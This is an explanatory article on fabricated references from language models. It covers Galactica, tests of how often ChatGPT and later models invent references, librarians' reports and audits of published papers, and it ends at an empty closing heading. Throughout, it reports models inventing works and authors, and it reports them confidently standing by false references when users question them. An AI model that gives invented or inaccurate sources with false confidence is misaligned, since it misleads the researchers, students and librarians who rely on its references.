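# Fabricated and misleading references from language models: what scientists and librarians have found

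## How a language model writes a reference, and why Galactica was withdrawn

A language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Many people use these programs to find and summarize research. Since 2022, scientists and librarians have documented that some of the programs' references are to works that do not exist, and others are to real works that do not support the claim. Here, a reference is the bibliographic entry for a work (author, title, year, place of publication), and a citation is the pointer in a text that ties a particular claim to a source.

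Fabricated and misleading references existed before AI. Researchers misremember titles, merge two papers into one, or copy a garbled entry from somebody else's bibliography. The librarian Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes how such entries spread from one reference list to the next. With a language model, though, invented references can appear without anyone being careless, because they are an ordinary product of the way the program writes.

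### How a model composes a reference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give a high probability to the token that actually follows each passage in a huge body of text. To write, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022), an article in the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, gives the example of a model that is asked why Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada. The model will explain the invasion, because nothing in the procedure checks whether it took place.

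A language model writes references in the same way. Suppose a user asks for an article on coffee and hearing loss. The training text contains many references, so the model has learned their form: surnames and initials, a year, a title built from the field's usual terms, a journal that publishes such work, a volume, and a page range. It fills each slot with something that is likely given the slots before it, and never compares the result with a catalogue of existing works.

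A language model often gets the reference to a famous paper right, because the same words recur throughout its training text and the likeliest continuation is the true one. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on computer science and found that the model reproduced references almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000 citations, but made up more for less cited papers. The test probably increased the number of made-up references, because its instructions didn't let the model answer that it did not know. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a model's memories of related papers interfered with one another.

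*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) checked each part of a reference separately and found that models most often got authors and DOIs wrong (a DOI is the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for an article). They made fewer mistakes in titles and years. Switching among eight citation styles made almost no difference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten newer models still fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references.

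A language model produces true and invented references by the same procedure, so they look equally well made to the reader. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2022) traces the problem to the training objective. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text in its training set, and a model that makes up facts can do well by that measure. A credible title in a suitable journal is likely text, even if the paper does not exist.

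### Three faults and one partial remedy

Three separate things can go wrong with a reference. In an invented example, a model writes that coffee protects against hearing loss and cites "Lindqvist and Okafor, 'Coffee intake and hearing in older adults', 2016".

- If no such article exists, the model has produced a **fabricated reference**. Many papers call this a "hallucinated" reference, and Tay calls it a ghost reference.
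- If Lindqvist and Okafor did write the article but published it in 2014, the model has made a **reference error**: the work is real and a detail is wrong.
- If every detail is right but the article found no link between coffee and hearing, the model has given an **unsupported citation**.

Searching library catalogues and databases will usually expose a fabricated reference, and comparing the entry with the publisher's page will expose a wrong year. A citation to a real article that doesn't support the claim passes both checks, so someone has to read the article to find the problem. A real title with the wrong authors could count as a serious reference error or as a fabrication, and anyone who counts these faults has to decide how to classify such cases.

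The main technical remedy is retrieval, which means looking up documents in an index or on the web before or while writing an answer. Tay describes one design that nearly rules out fabricated references. The database gives every passage a unique identifier. The system fetches passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model, which writes its answer and marks each claim with only an identifier. A separate, conventional program then checks that the system fetched the passage with that identifier and replaces the identifier with the full reference from the database, so the model never writes the author or title itself. The reference can still be wrong if the database contains an error, such as a wrong year, and the model can still produce an unsupported citation by attaching a valid identifier to a statement that the passage does not make. Most current systems search in some form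 before they write, but Galactica, the model that first brought fabricated references to wide attention among scientists, did not.

### What Meta built

Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022 with a paper and a public demo. Meta's Papers with Code team, which ran a website linking machine learning papers to their code, had built the model to help researchers cope with the volume of new publications. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argue that search engines point to knowledge without organizing it, and that a language model could store, combine and reason about the literature. They trained the model on 106 billion tokens. About 48 million papers made up 83% of that text, and most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases. The largest of the five versions had 120 billion parameters.

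Wherever a paper in the training text cited another, the Galactica team inserted the cited work's title and first author's surname between a marker that opens a citation and one that closes it. A user could therefore type a sentence, add the opening marker and let the model complete the citation. The team also tried alphanumeric identifiers in place of titles. Titles gave more accurate predictions, but the smaller models were more prone to make them up, which makes sense because titles consist of ordinary words. The team chose titles and noted the trade-off.

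To test how well this worked, Taylor and colleagues assembled three sets of test cases. The first paired 644 machine learning concepts, such as the image dataset ImageNet, with the papers that introduced them. The second did the same for 110 concepts from other sciences, such as the Breit-Wigner distribution in physics. For both, the model received a short sentence such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the opening marker. The third set, which was harder and closer to real use, contained 1,869 passages from papers held back for validation. Each passage stopped just before a citation, and the model had to name the cited work.

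The team ran two kinds of search on the same cases. A keyword search compared the words of the query with the titles and abstracts of all the references and with snippets of text that cited them. A "dense" search converted the query and each reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returned the closest match. The better version of the dense search had extra training on 10 million passages and the papers they cite.

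| Share of cases with the right work | Machine learning concepts | Other scientific concepts | Passages from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion parameters | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion parameters | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Dense search with extra training | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

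These results are impressive for a program working from memory, and they improve steadily with model size. The larger models were also less biased toward famous papers, though even the largest still had some of that bias.

However, the largest model gave the wrong answer for about 1,185 of the 1,869 passages, and the paper does not report how many of those answers were invented works, which readers need to know to judge whether to trust the model's references. Some of the wrong answers were surely harmless, since a passage may have several suitable sources and the test accepted only the author's choice. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, later recalled that the model would sometimes cite a general review when it could not identify what to cite, as Lambert reports in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. Such a citation is weak, but it leads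 the reader to a real paper. A search engine's wrong answers are also real papers, because it can only return what is in its index. Galactica could invent a paper, and the test scored that the same as citing a real but wrong one.

In the test, Galactica also didn't have to decide where a citation belonged, because a human author had already made the claim and decided that it needed a source. A model that writes a whole article has to make the claims too, and the test doesn't show whether it would find sources that support them. The test also couldn't detect wrong years or page numbers, because Galactica's citations contained only a title and a surname.

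The paper acknowledges that models which store information in their parameters may blend it together, which it calls hallucination. It notes "the strong case for using retrieval augmentation" in future research and recommends finding a way to verify what models generate before anyone builds products on them. Hugging Face hosts the model card, a short document of intended uses and known limits, under the title *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*. The card states more directly that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this, and that the problem extends to citation prediction.

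### Three days in public

The demo had a text box and encouraged visitors to generate encyclopedia articles, literature reviews and papers, a different use from the one the team had tested. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, announced that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". According to Analytics India Magazine, each result came with a warning: "Outputs may be unreliable. Language Models are prone to hallucinate text."

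Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried the demo on subjects he knew well. He wrote that the answers were wrong or biased in every case but "sounded right and authoritative". Vice reported that some of the demo's citations credited real researchers with papers that do not exist, or linked to non-existent pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. A real name makes a fabricated reference harder to spot, because a reader who recognizes the name has a reason to believe the rest. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Black also predicted that researchers might receive citations for papers they never wrote, and that other authors might copy those citations into their own papers.

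Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had Galactica write an encyclopedia entry about himself and judged 85% of it to be false. He complained that a decent system could have checked such facts online, but Galactica had no retrieval. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Chirag Shah, a colleague there, had a more fundamental objection. In March 2022, months before the demo, they had published a paper against using language models as search engines at all. They argued that people looking for information need several ways to explore it and make sense of it, which a system that matches and generates text cannot supply. Bender wrote of Galactica that a language model has no access to truth, only to the distribution of word forms in its training text.

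Other users deliberately sought absurd results and got papers on the health benefits of eating crushed glass. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2022), quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article that says users also got a history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, but the model stayed available to researchers.

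### The defence, then and later

LeCun first responded that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing" Galactica. In a fuller response in the comments under Gelman's post, he described Galactica as a research project and a "super predictive keyboard" for scientists. He compared people who prompted it about crushed glass to people who want to ban kitchen knives because knives can stab. Gelman answered that if Meta had put the demo online so that people could find its weaknesses, strange prompts were a legitimate way to find them.

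LeCun has a point about the crushed glass, since a tool that writes nonsense on request may still be useful to someone who asks for sense. But Black had asked about his own field, which is very close to the tool's intended use. The keyboard comparison also fits references badly. Someone typing on a phone knows which word they want and will notice a wrong suggestion, but a researcher usually asks for a reference because they don't have it.

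Taylor has been more self-critical. In a November 2023 statement, which Willison (2023) reproduces, he wrote that a team of eight had been overstretched and had released a base model "without checks". A base model has learned to predict text but has had little or no further training in how to answer people. The team had relied on four disclaimers about hallucination. They also wanted to see what scientists would ask, but Taylor conceded that they "should have known better".

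In the interview with Lambert, Taylor also said that the demo ran at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token over the most likely one. A higher value makes prose livelier, but in a reference one unlikely token can be enough to turn a real title into a fictional one. Taylor thinks that citations worked really well in the model and that the demo's settings spoiled them. This is plausible as a partial explanation, but it can hardly be the full one, because the model card lists citation prediction among the tasks prone to hallucination and the largest model missed nearly two thirds of the passages in the team's own test.

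Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and that trouble came when people suddenly expected a product that would write their papers for them. But some of that expectation came from Meta. LeCun had advertised a program that generates papers, and Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific writing, to build Galactica in as a "co-pilot for writing papers". Pineau said Meta withdrew the demo so that nobody would be misled into using it to write their papers. LeCun says the team, distraught at the reaction, made the decision itself, and Taylor has hinted at further reasons that he may not be free to discuss.

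Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but VentureBeat's article gives no figures for this. The nearest measurement is in the paper by Taylor and colleagues, who ran the model on TruthfulQA, 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects that test whether a model's answers are true. The largest Galactica scored 26%, against 21% for OPT, an earlier general-purpose model from Meta, and 19% for BLOOM, another open model. The versions with up to 6.7 billion parameters, trained on the same scientific text, scored no better than BLOOM. TruthfulQA also does not test references. To support Pineau's claim for references, someone would have had to collect them from Galactica and its rivals and count how many existed, and the paper contains no such count. Researchers soon made one for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November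 2022, thirteen days after Galactica's demo went offline.

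## Tests of whether ChatGPT's references exist

Walters, a librarian, and Wilder, a sociologist, had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews in the first week of April 2023 and then looked up every work in the bibliographies. Researchers still compare new results with those in their paper, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They tested the two models that ran ChatGPT at the time: GPT-3.5, which was free, and GPT-4, which cost $20 a month. Hicks (2023), in *No, ChatGPT Can’t Be Your New Research Assistant*, reported that ChatGPT had no internet access and that its training text stopped in September 2021.

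### How Walters and Wilder counted

Walters and Wilder chose 42 topics of the kind that first-year American students write about, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes, the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. They gave each topic to both models in a new conversation. The prompt told ChatGPT to act as an academic researcher and write about 2,000 words, with a bibliography of at least five scholarly sources. But no review was longer than 1,400 words, and 12 of GPT-3.5's 42 reviews cited fewer than five works. Together the bibliographies contained 636 references.

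The two researchers searched for each work in Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, PubMed, Scopus, the library catalogue WorldCat and publishers' websites. They counted a work as real if they found one with the same, or nearly the same, title and authors. If ChatGPT gave the wrong journal for a real article, they recorded a reference error. Before they called an article fabricated, they browsed the journal issue that should have contained it.

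Hicks reports that when *The Chronicle of Higher Education* asked ChatGPT for three articles on great white sharks, two of the articles it listed did not exist. The third had the title of a real book from 1998, but ChatGPT presented it as a journal article and credited it to the wrong people. Walters and Wilder would have counted that reference as fabricated because the authors do not match, although it would pass a test that compares only titles.

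| Share of references fabricated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All works | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |
| Journal articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |

GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on everything except book chapters, although there were too few chapters to say much about them. Nearly all the fabricated articles were attributed to real journals, but some of the fabricated chapters were attributed to books that did not exist.

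Walters and Wilder found at least one substantive error in 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's, most often in the year or in the volume, issue or page numbers. They do not report what share of all references were both real and free of substantive errors, but it can be calculated from their tables. Of GPT-3.5's 222 references, 101 were real and about 58 (26% of the total) were also free of substantive errors. Of GPT-4's 414 references, 340 were real and about 258 (62% of the total) were also free of substantive errors. About a fifth of each model's references were real but flawed, so GPT-4 did better because it fabricated a smaller share. A user who checked only whether the works existed would have missed about as many flawed references per hundred with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5.

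### Why the rates vary so much

Walters and Wilder also tabulated six earlier studies from 2023, in which 17% to 94% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated. The highest figure came from a geography study and the lowest from a medical study that counted only journal articles. The other four studies, also in medicine, ranged from 47% to 69%. Across all six, 51% of the 732 references were fabricated. Chance explains some of this spread, since two of the studies, including the geography one, had fewer than 20 references each. Later tests have shown that the rest of the spread depends heavily on what the researcher asks for.

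Fabrication rates vary by subject, even within one field. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders in June 2025. It fabricated 6% of the references on depression, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied much less. Across academic fields, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports the best results for AI research and the worst for structural engineering, where most papers are behind paywalls. Between 77% and 92% of the real works its ten models cited were free to read online, compared with roughly half of all published research. Here too, the models did best on works that probably appeared often in their training text.

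Error rates differ by the type of work cited. In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten references in each of five fields (*Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, 2025). Of the 400 references, 26.5% were fully correct and 39.8% were wrong or fabricated. The share that was wrong or fabricated was 12.9% for books and 78% for journal articles. Part of that gap comes from Microsoft's Copilot, which gave only journal articles and invented all 50, reusing the same authors, years and page numbers in every field and changing only the titles and journals. Without Copilot, the rate for articles would still be about 68%.

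Two of the eight chatbots, Grok and DeepSeek, fabricated nothing. But at least 80% of their references were to books, and the works that several chatbots agreed on were mostly famous textbooks. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a harder task, asking for blocks of 10 to 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. An automated check could not match 80% of the references from a newer version of Grok to any real work. DeepSeek had the lowest rate of the 13 models, at 14%.

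Models also do worse when asked about narrow topics or recent work. Buchanan's *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* reports that GPT-4 invented over 20% of its references in an economics test, but almost half when the question was very narrow. All ten models in *How LLMs Cite* did worse when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 19 percentage points on average. Xu and colleagues could not match 28% of the references dated 2000, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. A model can't have learned about papers that came out after its training text was collected, and papers from shortly before then will have left few traces in that text.

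Finally, the rate depends on how strictly the researcher matches references to real works. In *How LLMs Cite*, for example, the range of 11.4% to 56.8% is for unmatched references. A program scored each reference from 0 to 100 by its similarity to records in three databases, and treated any score below 80 as unmatched. In a spot check of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 were real works. If references with those scores count as real, the range drops to 9.3% to 23.8%.

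With either cut-off, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had fewer unmatched references than GPT-4o-mini, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had more than Haiku 3.5. A newer model is therefore not always a safer source of references, at least among these small, cheap models.

### Newer models, with and without web search

In 2023, the economist Buchanan expected fake citations to "be solved quickly". She thought the errors were so blatant and easy to catch that OpenAI would soon fix them. Web search seemed the obvious way to do this, but few later tests measure its effect separately.

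The largest test of ChatGPT as people use it comes from orthopaedics. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 the same 70 questions, based on the recommendations in four clinical guidelines, and requested references. They compared the 2,736 references with PubMed, the main index of medical research. ChatGPT-5 had fabricated 195 (7.1%), and 1,350 (49.3%) were correct in all seven details the students checked. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a fully correct list of references. ChatGPT could search the web, but the students did not control or record when it did.

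The 7.1% rate may be slightly too high, because the students also counted real works as fabricated if PubMed did not index them. It is also hard to tell how much the rate reflects progress, because Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier test on one of the same guidelines in which GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, fabricated 7.9% of its references.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on. They gave the models the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references. Since every paper existed, this tested for errors in references, not for invented works. The models searched the web for 97.4% of the entries, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. They got 92.7% of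 the individual details right for highly cited papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a model often finds the right paper and then fills in the details from memory. That seems likely, because a paper's fame should matter much less if the models simply copied what they found. However, search engines may also have had poorer records of the newest papers.

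In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the models from memory alone, with web search turned off. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. The passages may have made the task harder than usual, because 50 of the 69 contained a fabricated reference when they were published, and some of those claims may have had no obvious real source.

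Even when models in this test named a real paper, they often got the authors wrong. Typically they gave the correct first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both identified a real paper, with a working identifier, in about 77% of their responses. Every detail was correct in 54.6% of Opus 4.6's responses, the best result of any model, but in only 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 48.1%.

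| Test | Models | Web search | Fabricated | Every checked detail right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | No | 55% | 26% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | No | 18% | 62% |
| Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista | Eight free chatbots | Not separated out | 40% (includes wrong references) | 26.5% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Not stated | 20% | 44% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Available, use not recorded | 7% | 49% |
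| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | On | Not measured | 51% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Five models released in 2026 | Off | 35% | 32% |

These rows don't show a trend over time, because the tasks and the standards for the last column differ between studies. Bernstein and colleagues counted any discrepancy with PubMed as an error, while Walters and Wilder ignored formatting differences. ChatGPT-5's 49% therefore doesn't show that it handles details worse than GPT-4 did. Studies can also be published well after the chatbots were tested. The journal version of the eight-chatbot comparison came out in 2026, but the chatbots in it date from February 2025.

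Linardon and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o also needs correcting. They conclude that nearly two thirds of its references were fabricated or inaccurate, but their results section lists 35 fabricated references and 64 real ones with errors out of 176, which is 56%. The higher figure seems to come from their discussion section, which gives 77, the number of accurate references, as the number with errors.

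Web search probably explains much of the difference between 35% and 7%, but the two tests also used different models and different questions. Xu and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without online search and found no consistent effect. However, their search condition also told the models to reason step by step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. In their test, 51% of GPT-5's references were unmatched, seven times the share that Bernstein and colleagues found when they asked ChatGPT-5 about orthopaedics.

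Buchanan was right that fabricated references would become rarer. ChatGPT-5 invented about one reference in 14, whereas GPT-3.5 had invented more than half. But the improvement was not quick, and the remaining errors are harder to catch than the ones she had in mind. Anyone who searches for a nonexistent article will find that it doesn't exist, but a real article cited with three invented co-authors will turn up in the search and look fine. The newest model that Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026. Later models may well do better, but no comparable test of them seems to have appeared.

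### Why models still invent references

The simplest explanation Walters and Wilder discuss for fabricated references is that ChatGPT only predicts the next word. They object that a pure predictor should get every reference wrong, whereas GPT-4 got most of them right. They suggest that ChatGPT may instead recognize references and copy them exactly, inventing one when it fails to recognize which parts of the text are bibliographic data.

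Their objection is weak, because prediction alone can reproduce the reference to a famous paper word for word. Repeating the same prompt gives further evidence. In *How LLMs Cite*, 88.9% of the references a model gave in at least two of three runs were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Xu and colleagues also found that real references recur from run to run more than invented ones do. This makes sense if the model has memorized the real references and makes up the others afresh each time. Likewise, the models that Topaz and colleagues tested almost never repeated the fabricated reference a passage had originally carried, but made up a different one. Walters and Wilder offer no comparable evidence for a special copying step.

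References need different treatment from ordinary prose, because a synonym that would be harmless in most sentences can stop a reader from finding a work if it appears in the title. To correct such errors, Rao and Callison-Burch built a program that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases, and had each model revise its own entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Most of the remaining problems arose where the databases had no record or the model had started from the wrong paper.

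Another possible explanation is that the web contains many inconsistent versions of the same reference, but this explains reference errors much better than it explains works that never existed. Walters and Wilder point out that Google Scholar also gathers its records from messy text, and it has never had such high rates of fabrication. Messy data could still explain some of the wrong years, because a paper may have different dates for its preprint, online publication and printed issue.

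The last explanation is that, after a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to prefer confident answers, so the model may learn to give a confident reference when it ought to admit that it has none. Walters and Wilder suggest that this is why ChatGPT so often stands by its errors when a user questions them. Models are still bad at checking references when asked. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models whether each of 100 references was valid, with online search on, and the models were right only 38% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

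Asking for references contributes to the pressure on models to invent them. The ten models in *How LLMs Cite* gave no formal references, real or invented, in 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for them. Walters and Wilder required at least five references, and in one review GPT-3.5 supplied a bibliography of what it described as "sample" entries, not meant to represent actual sources.

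A model can also decline to give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 14.9%. The other 24 models refused less than 3% of the time, and most never did. Topaz and colleagues did not investigate why the two Claude models differed from the rest. Refusing was only a partial safeguard, since Opus 4.8 still fabricated 21.3% of the references it supplied.

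## Invented references in library enquiries and published papers

People who get an invented reference from a chatbot may ask a library to find the work. Sarah Falls, who heads researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, said in December 2025 that the library estimates ChatGPT writes 15% of the reference questions it receives by email (Vergano, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*). Only some of these emails contain invented sources, so requests for nonexistent works make up a smaller share, which Falls did not specify.

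Other outlets have misstated the figure. Popular Science's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI* applies it to "all the reference questions" the staff receive. An article quoted on the link-sharing site Seenthis says librarians waste up to 15% of their working hours on nonexistent records, but Vergano's article contains no estimate of hours.

Falls finds invented archival documents harder to deal with than invented publications. A real article is listed in a journal's table of contents and in many catalogues, while a letter may exist only in one box in one archive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large historical archive, has the same problem. Its *Important notice* warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. It adds that a missing record does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. The notice's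 claim that chatbots always produce an answer is too strong, since one Claude model declined more than half of the requests in Topaz and colleagues' test.

Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University's libraries, told WKAR that she cannot prove an article does not exist (*Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*). She can only tell the reader "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it". Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that a reference someone sent her led to a real work, even if the work was hard to get. Marydee Ojala, who edits a magazine for professional searchers, had expected requests for non-existent works to decline as people learned about the problem. In *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (2026), she admits that she was wrong and that the requests keep coming.

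These accounts are testimony and one library's estimate. None of them includes a count of enquiries from before ChatGPT, so they can't show how much the workload has grown.

Librarians also find invented references in published research. Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes an article on mental health after bowel surgery, published in a Springer Nature journal. A colleague of Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, could not find two of the works it cited. Waite opened the journal issues that should have contained them and found different articles. She then searched for all 14 works in the reference list and found that 12 did not exist.

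The author told Retraction Watch that she had used AI while drafting and had submitted the wrong version by mistake. She supplied a second list of 21 references, of which Retraction Watch could verify four, and then a third list of 25 that all appeared to be real. She said the article's claims had not changed. Readers therefore could not tell from the published list what those claims were based on. Tay reports that the article has since been retracted.

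### How Zhao and colleagues estimated the total

To find out how common such references are, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three repositories of preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The team worked in four steps:

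1. They extracted the references from each paper and isolated the titles.
2. They searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. Many of the rest were not academic works, or the software had cut their titles in the wrong place. The team used a small OpenAI model to remove the non-academic entries, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second search with cleaner titles reduced this to 1.54%.
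4. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if they found a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with that title. The rest were their final unmatched references.

A reference that librarians can't find in databases may still be to a real work, and fabricated references can also come from sources other than AI. Ojala recalls that someone once mistook the Czech title of an 1887 paper for its author, and nobody corrected the error until 1938. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes a made-up article that the publisher Elsevier used to illustrate its reference format. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database later cited the made-up article.

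Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to decide which individual references were fabricated. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they took that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the excess to language models:

Estimated fabricated references = (current unmatched rate − baseline unmatched rate) × number of references

On arXiv, for example, the excess was 0.39% in August 2025. The estimate of 3,353 fabricated references that month implies about 860,000 references in total.

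| Collection | Contents | Excess unmatched rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

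The team estimates 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for the whole of 2025. Their data stop in August, so this figure assumes that the trends continued for another four months. They also checked only a random 10% of recent PubMed Central papers, so they must have scaled up the result for that collection, which makes up nearly two thirds of the monthly total.

Most affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Papers by small teams and by researchers with fewer publications had higher rates. Fabricated references that named real researchers tended to name prominent ones.

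Zhao and colleagues also measured how many fabricated references get through existing checks. ArXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, but the manuscripts they rejected had fabricated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation. The team then checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

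The second figure covers only published journal papers, so it leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, give some evidence that editors catch many such papers. Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker to publishers, told them that it flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work. But journals also reject weak papers for other reasons, which would remove some of these references unnoticed.

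### Whether AI is the cause

The timing suggests that language models are responsible, but the steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. An earlier rise might have been expected, because the chatbots of 2023 invented a larger share of their references than later ones did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay lasted until AI search and research assistants made it easier to get references from a model. Researchers may also have needed time to adopt chatbots and finish their papers.

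The team also estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Subfields and individual papers with more signs of AI writing tended to have more fabricated references. The correlation across subfields was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between them. The link could arise partly because hurried authors both use AI for their prose and copy references carelessly.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly for niche journals, heavily mathematical papers and fields that leave titles out of references. These weaknesses also affected the baseline, so they would explain a high rate of unmatched references better than a rising one. Indexing delays could matter more, since the newest papers cite the newest works, but the Google Scholar search should have found many of those works.

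Checks by hand gave similar results. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, examined four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no untraceable titles in the 2021 proceedings, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers. The 38 include some titles that a model may only have reworded, as well as works that could not be found at all.

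Bienz and colleagues could not prove that AI produced any of the 38. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, and no paper disclosed using it for references. But one paper that disclosed using AI only for grammar included a genuine reference whose web address had a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT.

Authors sometimes confirm that a fabricated reference came from AI. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an alert that a dental journal had cited him. The reference garbled the title of one of his preprints and placed it in *Nature*. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference. AI very probably caused most of the overall rise in fabricated references, but a single one does not prove that the author used a chatbot, since people also copy references from one another.

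### Why the rates are lower than in chatbot tests

ChatGPT-5 invented about 7% of its references when medical students questioned it, roughly 18 times the rate in arXiv papers. The two rates have different denominators, because a chatbot test counts only references the model supplied, while an audit of papers also counts those the authors found themselves. Authors also remove some invented references before they submit.

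Fabricated references can be rare in papers even if chatbots often invent them. Suppose that authors take a tenth of their references from a chatbot that invents 7% of the references it gives, and that they catch half of the invented ones. Then 0.35% of all their references will be fabricated (0.10 × 0.07 × 0.5), which is close to arXiv's rate. The tenth and the half are hypothetical.

Title matching also misses references that combine a real title with invented authors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for these in computing education research. Of the 30 fabricated references they confirmed, 13 were wholly invented and 17 had a real title with at least some false authors. Zhao and colleagues' method would have accepted those 17, so their estimate is probably too low if such references count as fabricated.

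### What other audits found

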